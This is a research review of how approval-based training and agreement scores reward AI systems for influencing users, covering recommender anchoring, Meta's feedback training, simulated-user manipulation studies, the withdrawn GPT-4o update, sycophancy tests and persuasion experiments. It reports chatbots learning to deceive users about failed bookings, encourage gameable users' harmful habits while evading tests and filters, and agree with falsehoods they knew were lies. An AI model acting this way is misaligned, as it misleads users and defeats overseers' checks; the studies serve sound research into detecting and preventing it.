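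Testing whether people's preferences move toward a recommender also requires knowing what it recommends. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with automated accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican content. The study collected more than 280,000 recommendations in 323 experiments over 27 weeks and found that TikTok treated the two kinds of account differently. Such an audit can show which way a feed leans, but it involves no real users, so a trial would also have to measure whether people moved in that direction.

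### Ratings that move toward the prediction

Some online shops and streaming services show customers a prediction of how much they will like an item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. The customer later rates the item, and the company measures the system's accuracy by comparing the rating with the prediction. This score is based on agreement, but the customer has seen the prediction before giving the rating.

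In three laboratory experiments reported in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues varied the predicted ratings that people saw when rating television programmes or jokes. People's own ratings moved toward the predictions, an example of anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it. The journal article *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports that ratings changed in proportion to how far the prediction was distorted. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, so people were not reacting to the number alone.

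A simple linear version shows what this does to measured accuracy. Let *k* be the strength of the pull:

rating given = own rating + k × (prediction − own rating)

remaining error = (1 − k) × original error.

Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 0.3. A viewer who would have given a programme 3 stars sees a predicted rating of 4.5 and gives the programme 3.45. The system's error falls from 1.5 stars to 1.05, although its prediction has not changed. Every error shrinks by 30%, so the largest errors shrink by the most stars.

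Even a system that displayed random numbers would appear to have some skill. If its numbers varied as much as people's own ratings, the same pull would produce a correlation of about 0.39 between its predictions and the ratings people gave, although the true correlation is 0. In practice, people might notice that the system was useless, which would weaken the pull. When a system has a good reputation, people who think it is reliable move further toward its predictions, which makes it look even more reliable.

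This is the closest analogue among these experiments to an agreement score that rises through influence. The experiments show that the displayed number moves people's ratings toward the system's own position, and this movement improves the system's score on the usual measure of accuracy. The political trials on real feeds also establish causation, but they do not establish that people move toward a position held by the system or that the movement improves its accuracy score.

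It is less certain that people's preferences change than that their reported ratings do. The 2013 article describes the displayed number as an anchor for a preference that the viewer is still constructing, which would leave no settled opinion for the system to distort. But *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by the same group (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues), describes distortions in the ratings people report, which give the system inaccurate information about what they like.

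The 2019 experiments found the effect again and compared ways of displaying a prediction. Graphical displays reduced the effect more than numerical ones, but no design removed it. One cause was scale compatibility, meaning that people can more easily carry a prediction over into their answer when both use the same scale. To the extent that this explains the effect, people are copying a number, and their enjoyment of the programme may be unchanged. But scale compatibility was not the only cause, and the researchers cite earlier evidence that recommendations also influence consumers' economic behaviour.

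The accuracy score improves in either case. Adomavicius and colleagues' 2011 paper lists this as one of three problems with biased ratings. The other two are that the ratings contaminate the data the system learns from and that outsiders might exploit the bias to manipulate the system.

If a company tested a numerical and a graphical display of its predictions and kept the one with the lower error, it might choose the numerical one because it biases people's ratings more toward the prediction. The company could avoid this by hiding the prediction from a random group of customers and measuring accuracy only on their ratings.

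## Language models trained on their users' approval

A displayed prediction can slightly shift a viewer's star rating, but a chatbot has far more opportunity to affect its own ratings because users read a whole answer, or hold a whole conversation, before rating it. Developers can then train the next version on those ratings. Approval is an agreement-based score because it measures how well an answer matches what the user wants, and users always give it after the answer has affected them.

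### How approval becomes a reward

Most training on human feedback relies on paid annotators, who compare answers according to a company's guidelines. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the annotators' choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training on user feedback works in much the same way, but the signal comes from what people do while using the product, such as giving a thumbs up, sending another message or returning the next day.

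Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta tried this with its Meta AI chatbot. Users could mark an answer with a heart, and did so for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, 10% of them with hearts, to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one. They then trained versions of Llama 3 on a mixture of three rewards, for hearts, helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to a version:

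| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who typed gibberish. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Users may already have liked that tone, so the extra hearts don't show that anyone's preferences changed.

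There is still a serious case for user feedback. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the chatbot. User feedback is also free and plentiful, and it keeps arriving as people's needs change. It can also help predict users' behaviour. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The researchers suggest using this score to decide which versions to release, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

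### Three effects that can raise a rating

Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the sets on offer has it. The assistant could earn a high rating in at least three ways:

| What the assistant does | What changes | Rating after the chat | Rating once the television arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her that her brother's brand is the best, though it would otherwise have ranked it third | The assistant's answer | High | Depends on the television |
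| Falsely states that one of the sets has 8K | Her belief about the television, and so her judgment of the answer | High | Low |
| Persuades her that she doesn't need 8K | Her preference | High | High |

A thumbs up looks the same in all three cases. The assistant that agrees with the user about the brand is sycophantic, because it moves toward her view while her preferences stay the same. The false claim about 8K also leaves her preference unchanged, but she gives a good rating to an answer that doesn't meet it. Only the assistant that talks her out of 8K changes what she wants, and that might be good advice.

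### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when users approve of answers that harm them. They used simulated users, since repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people in such situations would be costly and might be unethical. Their experiment covered four practical settings:

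| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a habit such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, which makes the user more likely to try it |
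| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another played the user and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot toward the first group and away from the second, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two answers to the same question to compare.

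The chatbot was a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. At first it behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not need a long horizon to learn this behaviour. Exploratory runs of up to ten steps did not produce much more harm, but the training was too unstable for this to be evidence that longer horizons are safe.

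Williams and colleagues built the reward for harm into their simulation. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who tried the harmful activity in the advice setting had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Their results show that training can produce harmful strategies when users' approval rewards them, but they don't show how often real users reward such strategies.

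The conversations also show different effects. The political conversations show sycophancy, as do most of the therapy ones, where users already wanted encouragement. The booking conversations show distorted judgment, since users approved of a booking that didn't exist. The advice setting comes closest to a change of preference, because hesitant users became more likely to act. But a language model estimated that likelihood after a single short conversation in which the chatbot left out the risks. A user who tries smoking without knowing the risks may have the same preferences as before but a false belief about cigarettes. The researchers call their finding "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changes in preferences or values.

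### Singling out the 2% who can be manipulated

Most real people would probably not approve of a therapist encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users approved of harmful encouragement and the others did not. The chatbot received notes describing each gameable user as gullible or overdependent on it and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

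A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why being able to tell users apart matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that a user is gameable, *a* the rating a harmful reply gains with a gameable user, and *b* the rating it loses with anyone else. A harmful reply raises the expected rating if

p × a > (1 − p) × b.

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike and *p* is 0.02, the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If the notes indicate that a particular user is almost certainly gameable, *p* is close to 1 and even a tiny gain is enough. Paid annotators offer some protection because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

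The chatbot could also learn to distinguish gameable users from others when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, with gameable users owning items such as a lucky red armband and the others items such as a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the original descriptions. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later replies. It then made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

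This also made the harm hard to detect. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Even when every user was gameable, training often left these scores unchanged.

### Safeguards that partly failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have believed the problem was under control.

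They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

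Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had it write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice, including advice to take methamphetamine, as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

Other work supports parts of this picture. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether their answers to factual and coding questions were correct. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) groups the therapy and booking results with later findings that misaligned training examples and conversations with biased users can make models more broadly dishonest. It also lists newer countermeasures, including rewards designed to discourage deception.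 Meta's live test used real users, but it measured hearts and did not look for manipulation of a vulnerable minority. The evidence for such manipulation comes from simulated users and models that are small by current standards.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

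OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings.

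The updated model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs up and thumbs down, among other measures, so flattery can improve a model's results in these trials as well as in training.

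Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. In a shorter account published days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

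The episode is good evidence that a widely used model became more sycophantic, and reasonable evidence that training on approval contributed. It doesn't show that users' preferences changed. The update was available for less than a week, and OpenAI didn't report in either of its accounts what users wanted before and after using it.

### Sycophancy in later models

Sycophancy remains common in newer models, especially when users keep pushing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who was mistaken and would not back down. The user's opening question contained either a false factual assumption or a stereotype. The researchers counted how often a chatbot ended up endorsing the mistake:

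| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Between 2% and 8% of the false-fact results come from models that did not give the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, though its verdicts matched a human's in 88% of a sample. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but after 12 turns it agreed that the lights detect cars by weight, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. The simulated user never changes position, so this test can only show whether the model moves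 toward the user.

Few real users argue for 25 turns, and results from shorter conversations may look better. Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, although excessively discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. Researchers normally use programming interfaces, which can give different results from chat interfaces. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same prompts to four models through both.

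Sycophancy in a model does not prove that training on approval caused it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came in a later stage of training, which rewards verifiably correct answers. During that stage, the share of opinion questions on which OLMo 3 sided with the user rose from 82% to 94%.

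This is a useful corrective, and it is consistent with the experiments on user feedback. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers. Williams and colleagues repeatedly collected new ratings from the simulated users their chatbot was talking to, and compared its behaviour before and after training. A model may learn to flatter from its example answers, and training on approval can then increase the flattery.

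### Ratings given once the consequences are known

One proposed fix is to ask for ratings later. A user who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Suppose a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it does, so its expected value to her is −0.6. If the assistant falsely assures her that it has 8K and her estimate rises to 90%, the expected value rises to 0.8, even though the television is still worth −1 to her.

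In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the value she predicts "foresight" and the value based on what happens "hindsight". Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so their training method simulates the consequences. A language model plays a customer who talks to the assistant, decides what to buy, and rates the assistant only after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. False optimism no longer improves the rating, because the assistant's claims cannot change what the product turns out to be.

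When the researchers instead trained assistants on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of customers' choices fell. They then tested one assistant of each kind with 200 people, who received a shopping requirement, talked to an assistant and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their purchase had turned out:

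| Assistant trained on | Rating after the chat | Rating after the outcome | Actual value of the choice | Share with regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets it. The two assistants' ratings after the chat were almost the same, and a company that looked only at those ratings would have slightly preferred the assistant that led most people to regret their choice.

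This is strong evidence of distorted judgment in real people, and it shows that delayed ratings can help. It is not evidence about changes in preference, because the researchers told participants what to want and judged the outcome by whether it met that requirement. The mathematical argument for the method also treats a person's preferences as fixed.

If preferences do change, a later rating may not show it. A customer will still be satisfied when her television arrives if the assistant has talked her out of wanting 8K, and Alice was satisfied after her assistant soothed her into going back to fast food. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction has the same problem. Developers could ask users what they want before the conversation and judge the outcome against that answer, as Liang and colleagues did with the requirements they assigned. Like the fixed baselines for recommenders, this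 would remove the reward for changing what the customer wants but would also count welcome changes against the assistant.

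## Writing assistants and chatbots built to take a side

Studies of approval training show what chatbots learn to do, but hardly any of them measure whether real users change their minds. Persuasion experiments do measure this. Researchers give a system a position, randomly assign some people to use it, and compare their views afterwards with those of a control group. This can show that the system moved people toward its position, and how far. But in nearly all of these experiments, the system took a side because the researchers told it to, so the results don't show whether a system would learn to change people's views.

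### Writing assistants that favour one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

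Both assistants roughly doubled the odds that people would argue the assistant's side in their posts. The difference carried over into a survey afterwards, which suggests that people were not just accepting suggested words to save effort. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the survey's full scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

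The researchers asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. They didn't ask beforehand because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant had affected even participants' memories of their earlier views, by 14% of a standard deviation. Comparing people's final opinions with the ones they remember can therefore understate how much the assistant changed their views.

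In March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) describes the study's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions also moved towards its position.

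Another group in this experiment had no assistant and instead read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The list shifted people's views less than the live suggestions did, so the effect doesn't come only from the information in the arguments.

The second experiment added a baseline that the first lacked, by asking its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier answers toward its side, while the control group did not move. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Neither experiment measured how long the shifts lasted.

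In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions have this effect by interviewing 19 people who had just written a post with an opinionated assistant. They replayed each session on screen to help participants recall their thoughts. Suggestions often appeared before people had finished forming an idea of their own, and people then switched from thinking to judging the suggestion. They tended to keep it if they agreed with it or merely found nothing wrong with it. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another began typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing. Participants still felt in control of their text because they could reject or edit anything.

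Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had raised it, even after allowing for the text they accepted directly. People's own choice of topic may explain part of this link, because the assistant continued whatever they had typed, so someone already writing about mental health would see more suggestions about it. But the interviews make it plausible that the suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. If the assistant changes which considerations come to mind, it can shift people's opinions without persuading them by argument, which would explain why the opinions of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted.

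A developer might judge a writing assistant built to take a side with an agreement-based score, such as how often users accept its suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues found that people whose views probably matched the assistant's accepted more of its text. If the assistant draws users toward its opinion, they would therefore probably accept more of its suggestions the next time they write about the subject.

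### Chatbots that argue a case

A chatbot can argue more openly than a writing assistant. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on 30 political issues when it had personal information about its opponents. Lin and colleagues showed in *Nature* in December 2025 that a chatbot could shift voters' support for candidates.

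Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in *Science*. They had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them of a particular stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved 9.4 points toward the model's side on average, and those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

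Conversation persuaded people more than a single message did. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. The messages still had about two-thirds to 70% of the effect of a chat. The chats averaged nine minutes, long enough for many more arguments than fit in 200 words. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of interaction less well than the one with writing assistants, where the arguments were the same. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in a smaller experiment that also compared a chat with a fixed statement.

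Three ways of using personal information to tailor the arguments added 0.4 points on average, much less than the debates on 30 issues might suggest. Instructions to focus on facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

One part of the study did reward influence directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Meta's reward model worked on the same principle but predicted hearts instead of opinion change, so a company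 that already trains on user feedback would need few new tools to train on opinion change.

A chatbot can also become more persuasive without such training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in the models' later training. This gap is larger than the gain they predict from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. A developer that doesn't measure persuasion could release an update like this without knowing that it was more persuasive.

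### Experts, and how long the effect lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with expert human persuaders. Neither the 6,923 people they tried to persuade nor the control group, who chatted about something neutral, knew whether their partner was human. AI systems moved attitudes on UK policies by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent around eight hours preparing, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Of the people who began by opposing a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

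The AI systems' advantage came from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, they made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable at follow-up. A score that compares users with a chatbot at the end of a conversation therefore measures the shift when it is largest. The effect might not have time to fade in people who use a chatbot every day, but these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

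### When warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings did help against chatbots that argue openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds about housing or one of 15 other political questions. Some first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their opinions changed 48% less than those of people who saw no notice (95% confidence interval 37%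 to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

The warning may have protected people more than that figure indicates. The chatbot argued against the starting view of everyone who held a clear one, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. A warning can't prevent this drift. If drift accounted for part of the change in both groups, the warning removed more than half of the chatbot's persuasive effect.

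*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also finds that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. The study used 60 UK policy stances on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive, and showed some participants the chatbot's instructions word for word. Knowing only that a machine wrote a message seems to protect people less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

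A plausible explanation for the contrast with writing assistants is that someone who has read a warning can treat a chatbot as an opponent and look for weak points in its case, whereas a suggestion becomes part of a text that the writer considers their own. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed were confident that they could take out anything they disagreed with. But this explanation remains a guess, because the experiments also differed in their topics, models and wording. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each biased suggestion to have any effect.

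### The same credit for a falsehood and its correction

The most persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies for their predicted effect on opinion also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

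The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

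Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested directly whether truth has an advantage. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. Chance decided whether the chatbot argued for the theory or against it. Fact-checks classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of the experiments:

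| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at correcting one. An agreement-based score would count both as better alignment, because it measures only the distance between the chatbot's position and the user's, regardless of whether the theory is true. In the first experiment, people began at about 55. If the chatbot arguing for the theory is placed at 100 and the one arguing against it at 0, the chatbot that promoted the theory narrowed its gap with users from 45 to 31.4, an improvement of 13.6, and the one that corrected it narrowed its gap from 55 to 42.9, an improvement of 12.1.

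Comparing the chatbot with people's starting beliefs would not distinguish a useful correction from a lie either. Neither chatbot changed its position, so neither would get credit, even the one that corrected people's mistakes.

In the first experiment, users rated the misleading chatbot slightly higher than the one that told them the theory was wrong. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the correcting chatbot, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward the misleading chatbot. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the correcting chatbot had to challenge their judgment while the misleading one could affirm it.

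The truth did have some advantages. After correction, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory. Correction also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting the theory had little effect on them. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims more than reversed their effect, leaving belief in the theory 5.8 points lower than at the start.

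The last row of the table shows a remedy that doesn't require a better agreement score. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds and left correction about as effective as before. For the same model, the share of false claims among the arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% without the instruction to 5.9% with it. The remaining effect of 4.6 points shows that a chatbot can still mislead people with mostly true claims by choosing which ones to mention. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

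### Changing beliefs or changing what people want

An accuracy check works for conspiracy theories because a theory is either true or false, but it can't settle whether someone should care more about low taxes or well-funded hospitals. Support for a policy is an intermediate case because it depends both on what people want and on what they think the policy will do.

Suppose a woman wants young families to be able to afford homes, but she opposes a block of new flats because she thinks investors will buy them all. A chatbot convinces her that the flats will bring down rents, and her support for the plan in a survey rises from 20 to 60. Her values haven't changed. The survey records the same 40-point rise whether the chatbot was right about rents, and her new attitude serves those values better than her old one did, or it was wrong, and she now supports a plan that works against them.

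Much of the shift in opinion in the political experiments may reflect changes in people's beliefs about policies rather than in their values. In the 2025 study, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between experimental conditions, and instructions to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. This evidence is indirect because the main outcome was agreement with a policy stance, which depends on both beliefs and values.

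Giving money away comes closer to revealing a preference. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people divide a £1 bonus between themselves and Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. But the researchers had told the AI system to explain what a donation achieves, so people may have learned something about the charity without becoming more generous. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect the effect.

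A change in attitude also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizeable effects on political behaviour. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it also shows that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A chatbot may therefore bring people's survey answers closer to its position without changing what they would choose.

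*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied chatbots that were not instructed to persuade. It distinguishes a new verdict on one case from a change in how important a person's values are relative to one another, which could affect their judgments in many situations.

### Moral ratings after two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues do claim to have changed people's values. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each one, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the situation and tried to change the rating. In the other four, the control, it chatted about something harmless, such as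 whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each situation again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

The chatbot chose its direction from the first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and picked at random if it was exactly 5. The average ratings changed as follows:

| Situations | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
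|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The trouble is that high ratings would tend to fall, and low ones to rise, without any chatbot. A rating reflects a person's lasting view and also passing influences, such as their mood or how they happened to read the question. Someone who gives an 8 is more likely than not to have been in a severe mood, and will probably give a lower rating next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *r* is the correlation between ratings of the same situation on two occasions, then on average

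expected change = (1 − r) × (average rating − first rating).

The paper's results don't show what *r* would be over two weeks without persuasion. If it is 0.7 and the average rating is 5.6, ratings that start at 7.48 would fall by about 0.56 on their own, and ratings that start at 3.19 would rise by about 0.72. The table shows a fall of 0.67 and a rise of 1.48 after two weeks. Under these assumptions, chance would account for most of the shift toward leniency and about half of the shift toward strictness.

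The steady average rating for the control situations doesn't rule this out. It combines situations that people rated high with ones they rated low, so shifts toward the middle largely cancel out.

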